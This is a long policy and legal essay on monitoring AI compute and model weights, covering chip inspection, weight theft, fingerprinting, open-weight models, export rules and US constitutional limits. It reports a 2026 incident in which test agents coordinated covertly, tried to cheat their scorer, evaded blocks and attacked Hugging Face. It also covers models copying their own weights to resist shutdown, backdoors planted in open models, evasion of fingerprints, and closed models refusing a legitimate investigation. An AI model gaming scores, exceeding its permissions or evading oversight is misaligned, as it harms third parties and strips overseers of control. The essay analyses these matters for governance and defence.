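| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Usable fairly soon, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator did not volunteer | In use for other purposes, but intrusive and hard to share |

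The layers closest to being ready monitor people rather than machines, a drawback they share with tracking AI researchers. Protecting employees who volunteer information is much less intrusive than interrogating every employee, but employees can report only what they know. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as one of several weaker supplements, although much of the experimental work in 2026 was about it.

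Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and limit the connections between groups of chips to a speed that allows inference but makes a large joint training run inefficient. This requires only fairly simple equipment, but the operator must let the inspectors in.

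### When the monitor does not trust the operator

A determined operator may disguise its work, falsify records or corrupt the recordings that inspectors rely on. Baker and colleagues write that a monitor with ambiguous evidence can request clarification, open a focused investigation, carry out more intrusive checks or temporarily halt the cluster. Scher and Thiergart think classifying a computation from power readings would be difficult against a state, but more feasible with temporary access to the code.

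Each step is reasonable in itself, but together they mean that monitoring is likely to be most intrusive between rival states, which have the most to hide and the least reason to believe each other. Refusing inspection is weak evidence of a violation, since a military laboratory doing permitted work might also keep inspectors away from its code. An agreement could slow the escalation by stating in advance how much evidence justifies each step, much as Bellaby's ladder does for intelligence agencies. But the rules would have to allow for false alarms. If a single unexplained alarm entitled inspectors to read a firm's files, a check that began with power readings could let them read the files of nearly every firm within weeks.

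### Whether controls in chips create permanent surveillance

Critics can object that even a monitor with modest aims would create a lasting means of surveillance. A chip that reports large training runs this year could report political speech or a rival company's work next year. It might also switch itself off, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips that block prohibited work could be used against their owners. The dispute resembles the one over building government access into encrypted messaging.

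The usual reply to concerns about confidentiality is that engineers can design monitoring devices to limit what they disclose. A device might have no internet connection and send only a "yes" or "no". Both sides could inspect its code, and using it to stop a computation could require several parties' approval. Physical sensors could also record less. This matters because, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, researchers have recovered model weights from chips' physical signals and reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. Their own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, so a monitor has little reason to store the rest.

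This reply is fairly convincing for sensors, because a government that changed its aims would have to install new ones, and people might notice. The reply is weaker for chips whose behaviour depends on software. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved software, but whoever approves the software can approve a new version that reports more. The approver is normally the manufacturer, which a government could pressure. A limit on disclosure therefore needs either the operator's consent to any change or a design that nobody can change. A design that nobody can change would also prevent anyone from fixing mistakes.

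Another advantage of a separate device is that its owner can remove it when an agreement ends, whereas a function built into millions of chips lasts as long as the chips do.

### What each level would have shown in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they were first trying to cheat the program that scored their work and did not set out to attack Hugging Face.

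The first three levels of access would have revealed almost nothing. The chips could have been where their owner said they were, the customer was one of the best-known AI developers in the world, and the amount of computation could have been unremarkable. For example, if each of the 1,200 agents had processed 20 million tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters (both figures are invented), the total would have been about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/2,000 of the upper European threshold.

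At the fourth level, a classifier would probably have correctly classified the computation as inference. OpenAI could truthfully have declared a cybersecurity test. A model attacking a real company uses much the same computation as one attacking a practice target, so the power signature would probably have matched the declaration.

Network traffic might have been more useful. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, so a monitor given this information could have treated outside connections as suspicious without reading their contents. It might still have misclassified connections that went through a service meant for downloading software.

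OpenAI's staff had outside signs like these and misread them. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* says staff noticed the agents' unauthorised activity in May and blocked it, but the agents found other ways to continue. In early July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it broke down, and those who dealt with the failure did not know the agents were using the service to communicate. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

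The messages themselves, at the fifth level, did show what the agents were doing, but OpenAI already had access to them and for two months nobody understood what was going on. They were also hard to read afterwards. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used AI tools to help analyse the records. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

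The incident is a hard case for the third premise because the danger lay in what the agents did, and little of that was visible from outside. But it does not show that a government should read every developer's logs, since a regulator could have missed the same messages and would have held a great deal of information about other people's work. Requiring developers to search their own logs and report what they find would have addressed the failure more directly.

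Investigators need more than the agents' messages to find out why the agents behaved this way. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, although the first signs had appeared in May.

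## Monitoring model weights

When a training run ends, the developer can use the chips for other work, and the model remains as a file of weights. The fourth premise of the argument for narrow monitoring is that this file stays where a monitor can watch it. If it doesn't, a monitor could find every large cluster, identify every customer and classify every computation correctly, and still lose track of a dangerous model within hours.

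### Why a file is harder to watch than a chip

The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, which many offices have, sending them takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

The largest open model, Kimi K3, would take a little longer to transfer than Mistral Large 4. The Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 3.5 hours at the same speed. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Large 4, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a format that stores each weight in four bits, half the one byte assumed earlier for Large 4.

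Someone can steal model weights by copying the file, which leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing as it would be if they took a chip from a rack. They can then make more copies at almost no cost.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At the start of 2026, chip owners outside the five largest had more than four million H100-equivalents. That would be enough for half a million eight-chip machines, many of them able to run a compressed copy of a model like Large 4. A monitor could ignore nearly all of these machines when looking for training, but would have to consider them when looking for people running a particular model.

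Memory sets a rough lower limit on the number of chips needed to run a model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, which is within the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. Kimi K3 would need at least 20. But newer chips have more memory, and compressing the weights reduces the number further, so a limit designed to prevent training does much less to prevent the use of trained models.

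### Weights that only the developer has

The fourth premise is most plausible while the developer has the only copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. The developer can log every person and program that opens the weights, inspect storage devices before they leave the building, and limit how much data the site sends out.

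A limit on outgoing data can work because answers are tiny compared with weights. Suppose a site sends users 100 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, or 400 gigabytes in total, and a thief can hide stolen data in an extra 1% of traffic (all three figures are invented):

days to steal the model = size of weights ÷ (daily traffic × share the thief can hide)

1,000 GB ÷ (400 GB × 0.01) = 250 days

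This protection doesn't require reading anyone's questions, because the guard only has to measure the volume of traffic. But it gets weaker as the service grows or if the thief compresses the weights. If the site had ten times the traffic and the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft would take about six days. Barnett cites a paper on such compression, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

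There is also more than one copy of the weights to guard. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts many copies on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. If each copy takes up eight chips, a site that serves a model on 100,000 chips has 12,500 copies in memory.

These measures work best against outsiders. The developer controls the logs and the building, and Barnett notes that the developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than a thief could. A rival state's inspectors therefore couldn't treat the logs as proof that no copy had left.

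A developer also couldn't end the need for monitoring by deleting the model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even an honest developer may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, a government would have to keep monitoring its developer for signs that someone was transferring the weights elsewhere or using them. It could still miss a copy transferred before monitoring began.

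A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because every user had to go through its system.

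A developer that screens conversations for dangerous users has to monitor only a few places, but it has to screen the conversations of many harmless users to find the few dangerous ones. The developer already has these conversations, so screening them is easier to justify than having a government collect them, although it is still monitoring at the deepest level of access.

### Stolen weights

When model weights are stolen, investigators have a specific crime, a specific file and probably some suspects, which are good grounds for a targeted search. They could use the developer's logs to find the account that opened the weights and the address that received them, then seek a warrant for the machine at that address. The developer must have been logging access before the theft. But these logs mainly record the developer's own staff and software, so it can prepare for such a search without keeping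 records on the public.

Investigators may not know where stolen weights are. The thief may have carried them out on a drive, or sent them to a country that won't help. Investigators who recover a stolen file, unlike those who recover a stolen chip, may have found only one of many copies. If only a limited group has the weights, Barnett thinks authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

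It also matters how quickly staff understand the signs they see. OpenAI's staff saw signs of their agents' unauthorised activity two months before they understood it. In that time, a thief with a gigabit connection could send out more than 600 terabytes.

A model might even steal its own weights. Barnett discusses future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might not work. Nobody has shown that a current model could survive such a response, but the discussion illustrates how few moderate options remain if a dangerous model can spread by itself.

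### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody controls all the copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can no longer withdraw the model, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard on every copy, and anyone can run the model on a private system where nobody can monitor it.

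The model's refusals offer little protection. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times. Someone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

Model-sharing sites and licences still offer partial control. A site can remove the file, but this stops new downloads from that site only. It can also record who downloads the file, but that log would be bulk collection by the National Research Council's measure, since nearly everyone in it would be a researcher, a business or a curious amateur. Willison quotes a licence for an earlier Kimi model that required companies with very large products to display the model's name. Moonshot could enforce that term against a large company, but not against an anonymous attacker.

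### Recognising a copy

To search for a model, a monitor needs a way to recognise it. The simplest is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do.

Hashes work well for people who want to be sure they have the right file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia advise firms to check a model's cryptographic signature before using it. A signature combines a hash with a secret key, so it shows both who published the file and whether anyone has changed it. According to the paper, behavioural tests can't replace this check because they show only how a model behaves, not what it is.

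Hashes work badly against people who want to hide a file. Changing one of a model's trillion numbers produces an entirely different hash but has no noticeable effect on the model. Harmless users also often change files, by compressing a model to fit their chips or training it on their own documents, so a search for exact matches would miss their copies too.

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that should survive changes to the model. One kind is a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer in an odd, fixed way. Checking for it requires putting the question to the suspect model. Another kind is a pattern in the model's internals, which investigators can compare with those of a second model to see whether one descends from the other. This comparison usually requires access to the weights.

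Research on sabotage suggests that hidden features are easy to plant. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a back door in one of Alibaba's open models. When the model was given a trigger, it revealed a project's passwords or similar credentials. In another experiment, two companies planted a back door by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A fingerprint based on a secret question works in much the same way, but with a harmless answer.

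Fingerprints have generally survived ordinary changes to a model, but not deliberate attempts to defeat them. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained 11 models to give particular answers to secret questions, and the models generally still gave those answers after further training. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods by acting as a host who wanted to avoid detection. They defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints could therefore help a developer show that a careless company had copied its model, but they are unlikely to expose a competent thief.

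### Searching everyone's storage

If a government searched 100 million computers for every copy of a dangerous model, its software would have to open people's files on machines whose owners had given no grounds for suspicion. Opening files is the fifth and deepest level of access. If the government kept copies of those files, or even a list of them, it would have an extremely intrusive bulk collection.

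It could instead keep only the matches. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that ten computers hold a stolen model, all of them belonging to targets, and that 200,000 hold a published one, 20 of them belonging to attackers. It also assumes that the fingerprint test wrongly flags one computer in 10,000.

| What the government keeps | Share not about targets: stolen model | Share not about targets: published model |
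|---|---|---|
| Everyone's files | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Exact matches | 0% | 99.99% |
| Fingerprint matches | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A search for exact copies of a stolen file counts as targeted under the National Research Council's measure, because anyone who has the file is a reasonable target. The same search for a published file with 200,000 owners counts as bulk, because having the file is normal. If a government made possession illegal, all the owners would become targets and the search would count as targeted again, though nobody's privacy would have improved.

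Fingerprints bring back the problem of false alarms. In the example, they would flag about 10,000 computers that did not have the stolen model in order to find ten that did. Most alarms would be correct only if fingerprinting wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten million computers.

Matching against a known file is less intrusive than reading the owner's files, because the program checks only whether that file is present, and an official learns nothing about the owner's letters or photographs. But the program still has to examine all of them, which alone interferes with privacy under the European approach described earlier. The owner also can't tell from a list of hashes what the government is looking for, so whoever controls the list could add a leaked document or a banned book without the owner knowing. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it proposed checking iPhone photos against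 hashes of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud service. It later dropped the plan.

The search would also miss the attackers it was meant to find, because they can encrypt the file, alter it or keep it offline. Honest people would still have their computers scanned. Such a search would be hard to call necessary even if the model were very dangerous.

It would be better to check models where they run. Cloud companies could compare the models customers load onto rented chips with a list of stolen ones, without checking phones or laptops. Barnett mentions a stricter version in which chips run only approved models. A thief couldn't defeat this by altering the file, since the altered file wouldn't be on the approved list. But every customer who adapted a model would need new approval, and the check would have to cover even small clusters, which the draft treaty proposes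 covering for other reasons.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several companies publish the weights of powerful models, so a monitor cannot concentrate on custody and theft alone. Researchers have measured how long these models lag behind the best closed ones.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
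| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure is an average since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its work on the subject.

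AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months earlier on this test. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it uses only a small set of simulated networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results may not apply to well-protected companies.

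It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's later cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range, and Epoch AI's general figure grew slightly between 2025 and 2026. The true gap may also be larger than public tests suggest, because developers can tune models to those tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

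An average lag can also hide a large difference in a particular skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

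### How long narrow monitoring stays useful

Monitoring only the leading developers helps for a limited time, because others catch up. At the fastest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a new capability comes within reach of people with a hundredth of the compute in about 13 months. They may not have to wait for better algorithms, because if open models keep trailing the leading ones by four to seven months, someone else with a large cluster will train a comparable model and release it openly.

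A compute threshold might not flag that model either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the upper European threshold. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 11 times as high, though it labels that estimate speculative.

Attackers can make up some of the remaining gap by running an open model for longer. Goemans and colleagues write that governing AI through its models largely depends on closed models keeping their lead, and that extra inference shrinks it. At the prices AISI lists, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. However, V4-Pro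 was less capable on that test, and more attempts don't help with a step that a model can't do.

The hardware needed to run the capability then shrinks as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. If this holds for dangerous capabilities, a monitor who started with a few data centres would have reason to watch home computers about a year later. Epoch AI measured general performance, however, and AISI warns against applying its own cyber results to other fields, so the timing for biology could be quite different.

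A delay of four to seven months is still useful. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. It may not be enough, partly because attackers can also learn from the repairs. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Preparing for a new pathogen takes longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to develop, which was unusually fast.

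So narrow monitoring of developers gives governments early warning for only a limited time. They have longer to respond if developers report new capabilities during training rather than at release, but they lose some of that time if they react slowly. The lag also depends on companies' choices, and would grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best models.

### Waiting for evidence

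The US government gave its fullest answer to whether developers should stop releasing model weights in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to advise President Biden on models whose weights are widely available. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with agreed indicators, and act if the comparison warranted it.

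The case for publishing weights has grown stronger in some ways since then. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just used open models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after closed models refused to help analyze the attackers' code because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack.

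Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that open models support liberty by making it harder for a government to control people's access to information. When someone runs a model at home, no company monitors the conversation, and this privacy protects dissidents as well as attackers.

### Preventing training or release

Barnett argues that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained, because nobody can verify that such a model is gone or recall one that has been published. On this view, preventing one training run could spare many people from surveillance, since restricting training affects a few large clusters, while containing a finished model means monitoring everyone with enough chips to run it.

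Barnett's argument exposes a weakness in NTIA's approach. Acting on evidence works only if the evidence arrives while action is still possible. If the first sign that an open model is dangerous is an attack that used it, a government can no longer withdraw the model. But Barnett's approach requires a government to judge models before anyone has built them, so the government could forbid many that would have been harmless.

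Closed models usually show a new capability some months before open ones, so a government can test closed models to learn what is coming and decide whether the next comparable open model needs restrictions before its developer publishes it. This monitoring is fairly narrow, because only a few companies can train an open model near the frontier and each has the only copies of its model until release. Testing a model before release intrudes deeply on its developer but doesn't affect the people who would later download it.

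Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar middle position. It calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues there is no reason to exempt their developers from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

### Export rules for weights

The United States has twice tried to control weights through export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on advanced chips that also required licences to export the weights of certain closed models. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute and excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises that exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls. The exclusion had a practical basis, since an export licence does little to control a file that anyone abroad can download, but it also let developers escape the rule by publishing their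 models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Two months later, the administration's AI plan encouraged open-weight models.

The second attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that firms could download it and run it on their own hardware.

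The order applied to the model whose developer had the most control over its users, but not to the competing open model. Extending it to open weights would be difficult. Just Security argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

An American rule also can't bind the developers that matter most here, since Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China was apparently considering its own export restrictions, which might cover open weights. A month later, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) found the matter undecided. President Xi Jinping had called in one speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. While China remains undecided, the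 US government can delay the release of an American model, but a comparable Chinese one may appear a few months later.

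## Legal limits on compute monitoring in the United States

Any compute monitoring in the United States has to comply with the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. The First Amendment protects the right to speak and to stay silent.

No court appears to have ruled on a compute-monitoring law, so lawyers argue from cases about phones, emails and images of child abuse. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes from such cases that the government can probably make cloud companies report who their customers are and how much they compute, but probably can't make them look inside encrypted work. The argument has five steps:

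1. A cloud company that the law forces to search its customers' data is acting for the government, so the Fourth Amendment applies to the search.
2. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private.
3. Storing data with a cloud company does not end that expectation, except for records such as bills and usage logs.
4. Accepting the company's terms of service does not usually end it either.
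5. The First Amendment separately limits what the government can make the company say or build.

### When a cloud company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can look through its customers' files without violating it. Under the private search doctrine, if the company shows the police what it found, they can examine the same material without a warrant. The doctrine doesn't apply if the company searched mainly to help the government, because the company then counts as a government agent.

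Most of the relevant cases concern images of child abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report any such images they discover, but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had compared a customer's files with hashes of known images. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent. It considered whether Google had performed a public function, whether the government had compelled the search, and whether Google had cooperated with the government on the search. The government had not compelled it, because no statute required Google to match hashes. Other courts pay more attention to the company's motives, and some accept little evidence of them. In one case, the court required no evidence beyond Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose.

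Lu thinks the 2024 draft cloud rule would have passed this test, because it required companies to report training runs they knew about but did not require them to search for others. A law that made them scan customers' training data would probably fail. Nothing public suggests that the large cloud companies inspect the models their customers train, so they could hardly claim that they would have scanned the data without the law. They could point to their usage policies, which prohibit illegal and harmful uses, but that argument would not be very convincing from a company that had never inspected a training run to enforce its policy.

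Even if the company is not a government agent, officials may not search further than it did. This limit could apply if the company's software flags a training run and an official opens the customer's files when no employee has checked the alarm. Two appeals courts have held that officials exceed the private search when they open flagged files that nobody at the company has viewed. Two others, including the Sixth Circuit in *Miller*, have disagreed. According to The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, another appeals court deepened the split in March 2026.

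Neither view would help a compute monitor much. The Sixth Circuit relied on a finding that Google's flagging was so reliable that officials would learn nothing new by opening the file. An alarm from a workload classifier is far less informative. In the earlier example of 50,000 computing jobs, 96% of the alarms were false, so an official who opened the files would learn a great deal that was new, mostly about innocent customers.

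Whether the company is a government agent matters under the Fourth Amendment only if its monitoring counts as a search. A law requiring the company to count chip-hours would compel it to act for the government, but the counting might not intrude on anything the amendment protects.

### Encryption and Kerr's objection

Since 1967, courts have asked whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Customers who encrypt their files can easily show that they expected privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the cloud company even while the chips process it.

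For the second condition, Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, which courts protect. Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected to this comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code or in a foreign language. If the police lawfully hold a letter written in code, its author has no right to stop them from working out what it means. Critics reply that an encryption key, unlike a simple code, is practically impossible to guess, so encryption shuts people out as a lock does.

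Kerr's objection is weaker here than it might be elsewhere, because Kerr assumes that the government already has the encrypted file. A compute monitor would first have to get the file from the cloud company, and whether that requires a warrant depends mainly on the third-party doctrine.

### Usage records and contents

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. CCIA, a technology trade group, traces the doctrine to Supreme Court cases on bank records (1976) and dialled phone numbers (1979). A cloud company needs to know how many chips a customer used, just as a phone company needs to know which number a customer dialled. Lu therefore expects the doctrine to cover bills and usage logs but not encrypted contents, which the cloud company does not need to read.

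The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police carry out a search when they get a week of a phone's location records from a wireless company. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get data from Google on every phone within 150 metres of the scene during one hour, then narrowed the list to three names. The Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered a short period and Google held it. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

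*Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, strengthens the argument about contents. The Court compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That reasoning does not depend on encryption, but it may not cover everything people type. Fallon, a litigation lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

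Lu's argument about usage records relies on the fact that companies keep them for routine business purposes. That reason is no longer enough, because wireless companies also kept location records for business purposes, and the Court protected those. What the records reveal is probably more important. A phone's location can show that its owner visited a psychiatrist or a political meeting, whereas a bill for two million chip-hours shows only that a firm is training something large.

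The fourth level of access, the type of work, is harder to classify. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police searched a house when they measured its heat from the street, even though the readings revealed nothing intimate. A power meter outside a data centre also reveals some of what happens inside. But *Kyllo* relied heavily on the special protection of homes. A court might treat a monthly power total like a bill, and treat the detailed signals from which researchers have recovered model weights more like contents.

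These cases mainly limit the depth of monitoring, but its breadth also matters. In *Chatrie* the Court repeated its concern about tracking that "runs against everyone" and reaches back in time, as bulk collection does. Five years of usage logs on 50,000 cloud customers would have both features, though the logs would reveal much less about each person.

The Court's focus on private life also makes *Chatrie* more useful to a chatbot's users than to a company training a model. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would replace the privacy test with one based on property. A property test could help companies, since a developer's code and training data are its property wherever it stores them.

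### Consent through terms of service

The government needs no warrant if the customer consents to the search, but courts disagree about whether accepting terms of service is consent. In *United States v. Bohannon*, a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had consented because the terms let Microsoft access private files to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that customers could expect privacy in their emails even though the terms let the provider access them. A New York court took the middle position that terms count as consent only if they make clear that the company will actively help law enforcement.

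Lu finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none of them says it will monitor contents for law enforcement. Courts that followed *Warshak* would therefore probably find that customers had not consented to such monitoring.

A government could try to avoid this problem by requiring every cloud company to add a monitoring clause to its terms of service. Kerr argues that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent. His view is most persuasive here, because a start-up that needs a large cluster could hardly refuse the clause if the few companies that own most AI compute all included it.

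### Reporting facts and judging danger

A law that requires a company to report information compels it to speak. Courts normally uphold such a law only if it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. They are more lenient with some commercial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. The disclosure must be purely factual, uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, and it must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest.

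A rule requiring cloud companies to report, for example, that a customer used 10²⁵ FLOP in March would probably survive a legal challenge, because the companies already measure usage, the figure is factual, and national security is a substantial government interest. A company could object that dangerous customers will avoid the report by splitting their work into smaller runs, but Lu expects courts to defer to the government on whether the rule would work.

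The 2024 draft rule went beyond such facts. It depended on what a model might be able to do, but did not explain how to determine that. A cloud company would have had to judge what its customer was building, whether the model could do harm, and which uses counted as malicious. These judgements are partly opinions, so a court might apply the stricter test. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2024, when it held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

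The government could avoid much of this difficulty by asking companies for facts and judging the danger itself. A model's score on a cybersecurity test, for example, is a fact, even if people disagree about what it means. The developer is more likely than the cloud company to have that score, so it would make more sense to require the developer to report it.

### Compelled decryption

When customers hold their own encryption keys, a cloud company can inspect their files only if it builds a way around the encryption. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a shooter's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write the software would be compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

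Lu considers the argument strong for cloud companies. Their encryption expresses a public commitment to privacy, and requiring them to build a back door would force them to act against it. A court would then apply the stricter test, and a back door into everyone's data would be far too broad a way to find a few dangerous models. Determined customers could also defeat the back door by encrypting their data themselves.

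The First Amendment objection to a mandatory back door is the weakest step in Lu's argument. Courts have protected encryption code that academics publish to share ideas, but many distinguish it from code that merely makes a machine work. A cloud company could also build the back door while publicly condemning the law that required it. If every program that carries out a legal duty were protected speech, carmakers could use the same argument against rules on emissions software. Since 1994, federal law has required phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. That law generally excuses them from decrypting messages when they lack the key, but Congress chose to include that exception. The dangers of a back door into millions of customers' files are a better reason to reject the idea than the First Amendment.

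### Inspecting data centres

Lu's article concerns information that cloud companies hand over. A government could instead send inspectors, as it does to factories and mines. Inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence that the owner has broken the law if they selected the site under a neutral plan, such as visiting every cluster above a certain size once a year.

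Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found parts of stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law limits inspectors' discretion enough to serve as a substitute for a warrant.

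Preventing mass death would satisfy the first condition, and a carefully written law could satisfy the third. The second, necessity, is harder to show. A junkyard can sell a stolen engine within hours, but 10,000 chips will still be there when inspectors return with a warrant. An operator could stop a prohibited run and delete its logs in minutes, which is a reason for surprise visits but not for skipping the warrant, because inspectors can ask a judge for one without telling the owner.

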